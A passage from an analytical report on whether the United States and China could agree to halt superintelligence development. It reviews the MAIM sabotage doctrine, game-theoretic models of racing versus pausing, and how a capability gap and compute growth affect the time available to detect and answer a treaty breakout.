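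These alternatives give American export controls two opposite effects on a deal. Tighter controls on chips and distillation make it harder for China to follow closely, which should lead it to ask for less in a deal. They also support the view that the United States uses safety as a cover for containment, which should lead it to ask for more. The second effect is visible in the September commentary. The first, if it is occurring, would show up in private talks, so outsiders cannot say which is larger.

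### Sabotage in place of agreement

A state that feared defeat could also try to stop the leader by force. This option is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

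Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that if one state makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals face domination if it succeeds and keeps control, and the same catastrophe as everyone else if it loses control. Either way the rivals have a strong reason to stop the project, and data centres are easy to damage and hard to hide. A government could begin with spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then hack the power stations or cooling systems, and in the last resort bomb the buildings. No state should therefore expect its rivals to let such a bid succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that this already described the relationship between the great powers. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to distinguish ordinary projects from dangerous ones.

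If this argument is right, the gap matters less than it seems. China would not need models as good as America's to damage an American data centre, so the trailing state would hold a kind of veto. The leader would gain less by refusing a halt, since it could not safely use its lead. But the argument comes from three Americans, and it does not show that Beijing thinks this way or has planned such attacks.

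Critics have doubted that the threat would work. Soon after the paper appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned its comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike a nuclear-armed rival first because it suspects that a research project has gone too far. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would start a war, so American leaders might reasonably doubt that Beijing would launch one. Secret hacking is a more believable threat, but it is less likely to stop a project for long.

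Knowing when to act would also be hard. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that chips and buildings do not reliably show how close a project is to superintelligence. A laboratory could make the decisive advance through a better method, on hardware its rival had been watching for years. If AI research then sped up sharply, the rival might have only weeks to notice and decide. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a government can be dangerous without being certain, and that a leading state that knows its rival is guessing should be more careful. That is true, but the rival could guess wrong, and a mistaken attack would be as destructive as a justified one.

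Successful sabotage mostly delays a program. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI company with copies of its model in several places could resume a damaged training run elsewhere, so a rival would have to keep attacking. The threat of attack would also encourage companies to spread their work out and hide it, which would make later inspections harder.

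The two countries would not be equally vulnerable to sabotage either. The United States has more data centres and can replace lost chips by ordering more from Nvidia. China has fewer, and export controls would make each lost chip harder to replace. If better AI systems also make better hackers and defenders, the American lead in models would increase the imbalance. China, which has the stronger motive for sabotage, might therefore suffer more if each country sabotaged the other.

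China has a much closer target than Texas in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and where the most advanced American AI chips are made. The Cairo Review essay warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI with those chips, they might act against the island when they otherwise would not have considered it. A blockade would not affect chips already installed in American data centres, so it would do little to stop a laboratory that was months from its goal. It could do far more damage to one that still needed several years of new hardware, though at an enormous cost to China's own economy.

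## What formal models say about the gap and a mutual pause

Most reasons for accepting or refusing a halt, including the threat of sabotage, depend on how a government weighs winning, losing and catastrophe. Game theorists put numbers on these judgments by treating the two countries as players with a few options each and giving every outcome a value. They then look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table was a small model of this kind, with two identical countries. Other researchers have modeled one country as being ahead. They reach opposite conclusions about whether a wide gap helps, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a pause would do.

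### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

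Nobody can stop in this model, and the nearest thing to a halt is for every team to choose full safety. Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The trailing team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, take the lead, and expect *s* − Δ. The leader can afford to raise its safety until the trailing team is indifferent between the two:

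*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

When enmity is at its maximum, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If it is ahead by 0.6, the risk falls to 40 percent. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A gap of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by abandoning every precaution, and a leader that far ahead takes every precaution. This is a formal version of Amodei's case for building a lead and using it for safety.

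More surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two bitter rivals each have a capability between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety. The average risk of disaster is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, any two teams with similar capabilities cut back on safety, however strong they are.

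In that model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In an indecisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, so it takes more care. In a highly decisive race, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

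When the gap is revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, making the gap public increases the danger only when the race is very decisive. People who expect an intelligence explosion are in effect assuming a very decisive race, and on that assumption, news that China is only weeks behind would be bad for safety. Sacks, who expects companies to keep overtaking one another, could welcome the same news.

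American and Chinese officials have only partial knowledge of the size of the AI gap, because estimates differ so widely. Uncertainty has dangers too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages". According to the model, the United States might have conceded that it was far behind if he had proved it. He offered no proof, so American officials feared that they were behind without knowing by how much, and they built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case and three others to illustrate their results, so the cases do not test the model.

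### When a pause answers a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether two self-interested states would stop racing. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in May. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, each state either races or pauses, and five quantities determine which is better.

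| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap, combining compute, research progress and economic size | 0 at parity, higher as the leader pulls ahead |
| W | Winner's advantage: the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W | 1, so the loser gets nothing |
| C | Cost of losing control, compared with a safe win worth 1 | The unknown |
| σ | Uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence | 0.1 |
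| *s* | Safety level of the state that wins | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

The number σ here is unrelated to the function σ in CAISI's scoring formula. At a safety level of 0.85, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

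P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. This is the leader's base chance, and the trailing state's is 1 − P. With σ at 0.1, the leader's base chance is 50 percent at parity, 73 percent at a gap of 0.1 and 95 percent at a gap of 0.3. A state that races while its rival pauses improves on its base chance. At parity, it goes from 50 to 82 percent.

Racing therefore offers better odds of winning and a 15 percent risk that the victory is a catastrophe. At parity, pausing in answer to a pause is worth 0.5, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is about 1.6. For any gap, the rule is that a state should answer a pause with a pause if

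C ≥ [W / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × (rival's base chance) − 1

With the values in the example, this becomes

C ≥ 5.18 × (rival's base chance) − 1

The rival's base chance of winning matters because a state can gain from racing only by reducing that chance. A leader whose rival has a 5 percent chance has almost nothing to gain, so it pauses however small C is. The trailing state has much more to gain, so it must fear loss of control much more before it pauses.

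Pausing while the rival races is far harder to justify, because the pausing state's own chance of winning then collapses. In that case the multiplier is 19.7 instead of 5.18. The formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Gap Δ | Leader, if the rival pauses | Trailing state, if the rival pauses | Leader, if the rival races | Trailing state, if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
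| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | Always pauses | 3.9 | Always pauses | 17.8 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four worlds. In Preemption, both states race and no other outcome is stable. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so each state will pause only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing state races to catch up.

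At parity, the two countries are in Preemption until C reaches 1.6, in Trust from 1.6 to 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above 8.9. A mutual pause therefore becomes possible with less fear of losing control than at any other gap size, but a mutual race also remains possible at levels of fear that would rule it out elsewhere. Two equal governments that both think losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good could still race, because neither dares to pause first.

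A gap of 0.3 has the opposite effects. When C is below 3.9, the trailing state races and the leader does not, an outcome called Subversion. When C is above 3.9, both pause, and a mutual race is not stable because the leader would pause whatever the trailing state did, and the trailing state would then do best to pause too. A narrow gap would therefore favour a halt if governments put C at 2, but a wide gap would make a halt more dependable if they put it at 5. Estimating how high governments actually put C requires evidence about shared fear of losing control.

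The thresholds also fall if winning matters less or success is less certain. At parity, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the minimum C for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, and doubling σ has almost the same effect. These numbers illustrate the direction of each influence and are not predictions. Nobody knows what value of Δ corresponds to a lag of seven months or to a lead of five to one in compute.

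### What the pause costs the leader

The leader's willingness to pause in this model depends on the assumption that each state keeps its base chance of winning after a mutual pause. A leader with a gap of 0.3 can stop, take every precaution, and still have a 95 percent chance of being first to a safe superintelligence. Racing against a pausing rival would raise that chance to 99 percent, but with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues accept that such a leader gives up nothing by taking precautions.

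The trailing state has a 5 percent chance of winning under the same pause. It would agree only because it fears racing more than near-certain defeat, which is close to what Chinese commentators mean by being "locked in."

The only kind of halt that fits this description is a freeze in place that lasts until superintelligence can be made safe, after which the leader finishes first. The proposals with detailed texts don't fit, because the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted could last for decades without a winner, and Plan A is designed to bring the two countries level.

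The result changes if the pause ends in a tie. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and a common ceiling gives each country an even chance of winning after the halt. The leader would get 0.5 from pausing and 0.99 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing while its rival pauses. It would therefore pause only if C were at least 2.3, whereas before it would have paused at any value of C. The trailing state's chance of winning would rise from 5 to 50 percent. Racing would give it at most 0.16, so it would always prefer the pause.

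The reluctant party is now the leader instead of the trailing state, though the gap is the same. In a model of this kind, a negotiator has to know both the size of the gap and how the halt would affect it to tell which government will be harder to persuade.

### Whether a leader would sign an equal treaty

In an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie start with two rival powers on equal terms. They ask whether the two would join a treaty that relied on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), and whether they would stay in it. FlexHEGs are proposed devices fitted to AI chips that could prove what a chip had been used for or block forbidden uses.

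The treaty is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth U(W), and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe. A state does better inside the treaty if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) is at most 1.5, because governments care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and that P(doom) is at least 0.1. At those limits, the left side is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the chance of winning, so a state should join if its chance is below 74 percent.

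Aarne and Petrie add that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. It would not if U(W) were 1.5 and P(doom) were 10 percent, because it would then value the race at 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 and the treaty at 1. But they chose that U(W) as an upper limit and that P(doom) as a lower one. The leader would join if P(doom) were above about 17 percent or if U(W) were below about 1.39, and a government could reasonably believe either. The trailing state would join even at the original two values, because with a 20 percent chance of winning it would value the race at only 0.27.

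A wider gap makes the leader less willing to join a pause. If U(W), the value the leader places on winning, is 1.5, a leader that is sure to win if the race does not end in catastrophe joins only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above one in three. A leader with even odds of winning would join even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. A higher U(W) also makes the leader less willing to join. At a U(W) of 2, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning a race that does not end in catastrophe joins only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 37.5 percent. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests a high U(W).

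Aarne and Petrie note that the trailing state could offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leader. When the leader narrowly prefers to stay out, a concession that raised the treaty's value to it by more than 8 percent would be enough to bring it in. Allowing the leader more chips might achieve this. China would have a lot of room to offer such a concession, since on these numbers the treaty is worth almost four times as much to it as the race.

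The weakest assumption is that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by machines, which makes racing somewhat more attractive. The effect is small for a leader that thinks it is unlikely to lose, and larger for the trailing state. If defeat were worth 0.2, the trailing state would value the race at about 0.41, still well below 1.

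The same inequality describes the temptation to cheat later, with P(win) as the chance of winning after a breakout. That chance depends mainly on how quickly the other side notices the breakout.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected than that both did. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show when that description is right.

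Each of their two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one has a chance of *x*, which is below a half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*

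The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If A is 10, B is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. With a cost of 1, both countries accelerate. With a cost of 3, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back. But each accelerates if it expects the other to, because it would then bear the cost either way, and holding back would also lose it ground. Abraham and her colleagues call this a coordination game, and other writers call it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has the same structure as the Trust world.

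In a prisoner's dilemma, a government wants to race even if it is sure its rival will stop, so an agreement needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, good evidence that the rival has stopped is enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. They start from the usual case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If those assumptions are true, they say, a race also makes great-power war and loss of control of the AI more likely, and it threatens liberal democracy at home.

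A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a more pessimistic result. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential risks that build up over time. Root therefore disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than the names of their games suggest, because which game applies depends on how large the danger is compared with the prize.

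Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the contest, and until then each country earns ordinary returns from its current AI. In the earlier example, the net gain from accelerating alone is 0.8 (1.8 minus 1). If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country holds back only if doing so earns it at least 0.8 more per round in ordinary returns than accelerating would. If the chance is 10 percent, it needs only about 0.09 more. Holding back may not earn even that much, since a country that accelerates alone would probably earn more from AI in the meantime. The threat that the rival would then accelerate for good could still deter a country from accelerating, if the rival could detect that it had.

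Their countries are identical, so the RAND report gives no direct answer about the gap. Abraham and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to later work. But one can borrow the odds that Roussel and colleagues use and see how much a country's chance of winning improves when it races against a rival that holds back:

| Gap Δ | Leader's gain | Trailing state's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 points | 32 points |
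| 0.1 | 19 points | 35 points |
| 0.3 | 4 points | 14 points |

Combined with the RAND payoffs, these gains mean that the trailing state is slightly more tempted at a small gap than at parity, and both countries are much less tempted at a wide gap. Using the same odds, Roussel and colleagues found that the trailing state needs more fear as the gap widens.

The models differ in when recklessness causes harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe happens only if the reckless state wins, so a trailing state can gamble with little added danger. If it races at a gap of 0.3, it has an 18 percent chance of winning and adds less than 3 percent to the risk of catastrophe. In the RAND model, everyone is harmed as soon as either country accelerates, whoever is first.

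RAND's assumption is probably closer to the truth. A laboratory in second place could also lose control of a dangerous system, and it might keep building one after its rival had finished. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous overall when the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. If RAND's assumption is closer, the 3.9 that Roussel and colleagues require of a state far behind is too high, because a Chinese government that understood the danger from its own laboratories would be more willing to stop than their formula implies.

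### A gap of middling size

Stafford and Trager modeled a deal between a leading and a trailing state in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. The trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Because the trailing state keeps learning, it could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Paying the trailing state with money works less well, because a leader that got far enough ahead could stop paying.

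In one formal model, when the rewards for being first are high, two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader shares research, and in return the trailing state gives up the race. A state that is far behind cannot make the leader offer anything, and one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. This bargain restrains only the trailing state, so it is not a mutual halt, but it suggests why China might want American research as part of a deal for one.

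The rivals' hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a moderately hostile trailing state does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile state that is close behind takes less care over safety to get ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up.

Advocates of a halt should be careful about combining these results. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader loses nothing by stopping, but only if the halt preserves its lead. In Aarne and Petrie's, the trailing state signs willingly, but only if the benefits are shared equally. No single treaty can meet both conditions, so persuading China to accept a freeze, or the United States to accept a tie, still takes fear of catastrophe or compensation.

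| Model | What a wider gap does | The assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Makes the leader safer, if both know the gap | The trailing team can overtake only by taking more risk than the leader |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lowers the risk if both know the gap, but may not if they are guessing | A state that can see it is far behind competes less |
| Roussel and colleagues | Makes the leader readier to pause and the trailing state less ready | A pause leaves each side's chance of winning as it was |
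| Aarne and Petrie | Makes the leader less ready to sign and the trailing state readier | The treaty is worth the same to both |
| Abraham and colleagues, with unequal odds added | Weakens the temptation to race on both sides once the gap is wide | Either side's racing endangers both, whoever wins |
| *The IAEA Solution* | Helps up to a point, then prevents a bargain | The trailing state must be able to threaten to resume the race |
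| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Lowers the risk between moderate rivals, but not always between bitter ones | A very hostile state close behind will gamble to get ahead |

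## How the gap sets the time to answer cheating

Any government that signed a halt would want to know how much time it would have to respond if the other side cheated. Nuclear negotiators face the same problem and use the term breakout time for how long a country would need to make the material for one bomb if it dropped its restraints. The Obama administration defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly by saying that it lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. A year would give other governments time to notice the cheating, argue about the evidence and act.

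AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Analysts often use the moment when the cheater overtakes the level at which its rival stopped. Knowledge is also easier to move than uranium, because a laboratory can copy a training method or a whole model over the internet. And cheating could get faster every year if a country kept building data centres during a halt, whereas a fixed number of centrifuges makes bomb material at a fairly steady rate.

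In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) builds a model around that growth in computing power. The model calculates how long the trailing state would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and how effective inspections would have to be to keep the trailing state from trying.

### Why a six-month lag can take a year to close

In the model, the trailing state improves in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. It also learns from the leader, for instance by reading its papers or distilling its models, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. Gan calls this diffusion. If the gap is G, the trailing state moves at a speed of *a* + δG. When the leader stops, the gap closes quickly at first and then ever more slowly, because less and less remains to copy. The catch-up time is

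T = ln(1 + δG/*a*) / δ

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In the earlier example, two states' best models score 100 and 94, and the trailing state gains a point a month. If 0.2 of that point comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, then diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap, in points | Trailing state's speed, in points a month |
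|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2 |

The trailing state starts six months behind but takes twelve months to catch up. It closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

The twelve months, however, is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with a lag of four to eight months. Gan then calculated how much of the trailing state's progress must come from diffusion for both to be true. The share is about 80 percent with a six-month lag, 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. If Chinese laboratories mostly copy, the formula gives American officials a reason to expect more time than the lag suggests, but nobody has measured how much they copy. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up about six months after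 an American halt, which in effect assumes that its progress would not slow.

Diffusion may also not fade the way it does in the model. During a halt, followers could still distil or steal the leader's best AI model, and copying a finished model may be no harder when the gap is small. But followers also learn a good deal from watching new work appear, and a halt would end that.

The same reasoning applies to a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader in the example moved at half a point a month, the trailing state would never overtake it, because it advances only 0.2 points a month by itself. But the gap would shrink towards 2.2 points, where the catch-up time is under seven months. The leader would have only a little over half as much time as before to deal with a surprise, though it would still be visibly ahead.

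### Why the time shrinks during a halt

If both countries obey a halt, the gap between their models stays the same. Gan's main claim is that the time the trailing state would need to close the gap by cheating still falls. He assumes both countries keep adding chips, to serve customers and do safety research, and that their compute doubles every six months. After a year, each would have four times the compute, which in his model makes research twice as fast. A trailing state that cheated then would therefore do its own research at twice the speed of one that cheated on the first day.

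| Month of the halt when cheating begins | Catch-up time, in months | Slowest inspection that would still deter, in average months to a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

If inspectors always took ten months to discover a breakout, they would discover one that began on the day of signing before the cheater caught up. If the breakout began a year later, the cheater would catch up about six weeks before inspectors discovered it.

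The leader has somewhat less time to respond to cheating than the other side needs to catch up, because the leader also needs time to restart. A 1989 American study of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. A government can lose months on any of these. Restarting would probably take longer as a halt went on, since researchers would have found other work.

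### What it would take to deter a breakout

The right-hand column of the table comes from a game in which each country weighs a breakout against the chance that inspectors catch it. Gan gives both countries the same values: 2.5 if both keep to the halt, 1 if both race, 3.2 for a country that breaks out and meets no response, and 0.6 for one that waits while its rival advances. If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the other side restarts and both countries race. Call the chance of that *q*. Cheating then does not pay if

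3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 32 percent. The inspectors do not have to be very good. With a twelve-month window, they would reach 32 percent even if a finding took them 31 months on average, because some findings would come early.

Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from a halt over a race. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 produces a finding every 18 months on average, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. With no delay in restarting, the window falls below 6.9 months when the halt is 18.9 months old. After that, inspection fast enough to deter cheating would cost a government more than it gains from the halt.

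| Cost of monitoring | Window needed, in months | Last month the halt holds, if the response is immediate | With a one-month delay | With a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Gan's assumption | 3.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's assumption | 6.9 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double Gan's assumption | 13.8 | Never | Never | Never |

At double the cost, the halt cannot start, because the window needed is longer than the twelve months available on the first day. The model's range ends at month 31.8 because by then a cheater would not have time to draw level before the scheduled restart at month 36. If the two countries also committed to the same amount of safety research and let each other check it, the halt would be worth more to both and would hold until month 25.5 at the baseline cost.

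The threat to restart must also be believable. It is here, because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6, but it could stop being believable if a race looked likely enough to end in catastrophe.

A 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time makes cheating a bad bet for a government that goes by average outcomes, but about two out of three breakouts would still succeed, which might alarm a defence minister. If Washington insisted on a 90 percent chance, inspection would have to work six times as fast. Neither country would pay for that, even at the start, unless monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

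80,000 Hours, summarising Plan A, puts the first equipment for verifying data centres at a few billion dollars, and later equipment at 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new centre. That is little next to what American companies are spending. But the secrets that inspection exposes may matter more than the money, and Gan counts only resources. He does acknowledge an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. A Chinese general who feared that inspectors would pick targets as well as count chips would weigh that danger far more heavily than the money.

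### Rivals that are more alike

Gan's results on how similar the rivals are bear directly on whether a wide or narrow gap favours a halt. He keeps the lag at six months and gives the trailing state more and more compute, so that it relies more on its own research and less on copying. The compute shares in the table follow from his rule that four times the compute doubles research speed.

| Trailing state's compute, as a share of the leader's | Share of its progress from copying, at the start | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Catch-up time after 24 months | Last month the halt holds |
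|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (main example) | 81 percent | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 7 percent | 61 percent | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 18 percent | 41 percent | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 50 percent | None | 6.0 | 1.7 | Never |
| 100 percent | None | 4.4 | 1.2 | Never |

A trailing state with as much compute as the leader would need less time to catch up than its lag, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The lag alone is therefore a poor guide to how much time Washington would have to respond. A lead in compute can substitute for a lead in models. If the trailing state did no copying, the leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of a rival with equal compute for a halt to work at all, but only 4.9 months ahead of a rival with a quarter as much.

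The main example is a poor match for China. It gives the trailing state only 2 percent of the leader's compute, because no larger share is consistent with a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up. Estimates put China's compute at between about an eleventh and a fifth of the American total. If Chinese laboratories use their chips as well as American laboratories do, China belongs near the 7 percent row, where the halt lasts eight months, and the 18 percent row, where it lasts two and a half months.

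Even those rows may overstate the time available to respond. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) explains that the compute in a single project is what matters. It put Google, probably the American company with the most, at about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. If the Chinese government decided to break out of a halt, it could pool its companies' chips, and its research would speed up overnight.

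Two countries with equal models and compute would have no window on this measure, because whoever cheated would be ahead on the first day. Gan therefore asks how long a lead would have to be to become decisive. If six months were enough, no halt would hold. If the cheater needed nine months, a halt would hold until month 5.7, and if it needed twelve, until month 12.4. If the cheater had to get all the way from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed in the model, the halt would last until month 22.8. Near-equals can therefore keep a halt only if they believe that a short lead gives little advantage, and the opposite belief is common in Washington.

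A wide gap also gives the trailing state more reason to cheat. In the main example, each country would end up with half the control if both raced. If the leader would get 55 percent, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 percent to month 2.9. The halt preserves these shares, so a trailing state with a small share gains less by keeping to it, while a successful breakout would still win everything. A bigger American lead would give the United States longer to respond to a Chinese breakout but give China more reason to attempt one. The model does not connect the two effects, so it cannot show which would be larger.

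### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates in these tables are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and to strategic control. Those values and the price of monitoring determine when the halt fails. The lag, the catch-up time and the 18-month transition to superhuman science come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The paper is one economist's draft, and no journal has reviewed it. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of it himself.

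The most dependable finding seems to be that catch-up time falls throughout a halt, which holds under every setting he tries as long as compute keeps growing. The last date depends more on the assumptions. Doubling the length of the passage to superhuman science moves it only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but compute that doubled every three months would bring it forward to month 10.9.

Being overtaken may not mean defeat. In Gan's main example, suppose China cheats from the first day and the United States does nothing until the 36 months are up. China passes the frozen American models but then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the American pace. The United States restarts on schedule and still reaches superhuman science first, in month 39.6. In that case, a breakout is worth attempting for China only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for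 a devastating cyberattack. China would be harder to overtake again with the compute it probably has.

The game also leaves out false alarms. Its inspectors report only actual breakouts, but real inspectors would sometimes mistake unusual electricity use for a training run, and a government that restarted on weak evidence would end a halt that nobody had broken. Even where the model's numbers make a halt stable, a mutual race is stable too, as in the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues.

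### If the halt also froze the number of chips

The window shrinks because compute grows, so a halt that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep it from shrinking. On Gan's assumptions, the catch-up time would stay at its first-day value. That value would be above twelve months, because the cheater's compute would no longer grow while it was cheating. Even halving the growth of the trailing state's research capacity raises the first-day figure to 13.3 months.

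The chip freeze would work only if methods also stopped improving. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, which helps a cheater about as much as tripling its chips. Gan's compute grows fourfold a year, so a chip freeze that left research alone might slow a cheater's progress by only about a fifth.

Plan A does the reverse. Its designers want compute to grow during the slowdown and methods to change as little as possible, because new methods leak to any hidden project, while new chips in audited data centres do not. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised this for storing up "dry tinder", meaning chips that either country could turn to forbidden research within days if the deal broke down. Both sides have a point, because adding chips is safer if the threat is a hidden project but more dangerous if a government seizes its own declared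 data centres.

Plan A provides for destroying new compute if the deal fails. In Gan's terms, this would set the clock back to the first day, because a country that broke out would have only its old chips to use. Destroying new compute would not affect chips that inspectors had never counted.

### Projects that inspectors never see

The cheater in Gan's model secretly uses its whole national research programme, so it would have to fake the records of data centres that inspectors visit. A hidden project would have far fewer chips but could run for much longer before anyone noticed.

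China already has chips that appear in no official sales record. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time, similar to what xAI had. Many of these chips are presumably in ordinary company data centres rather than secret ones.

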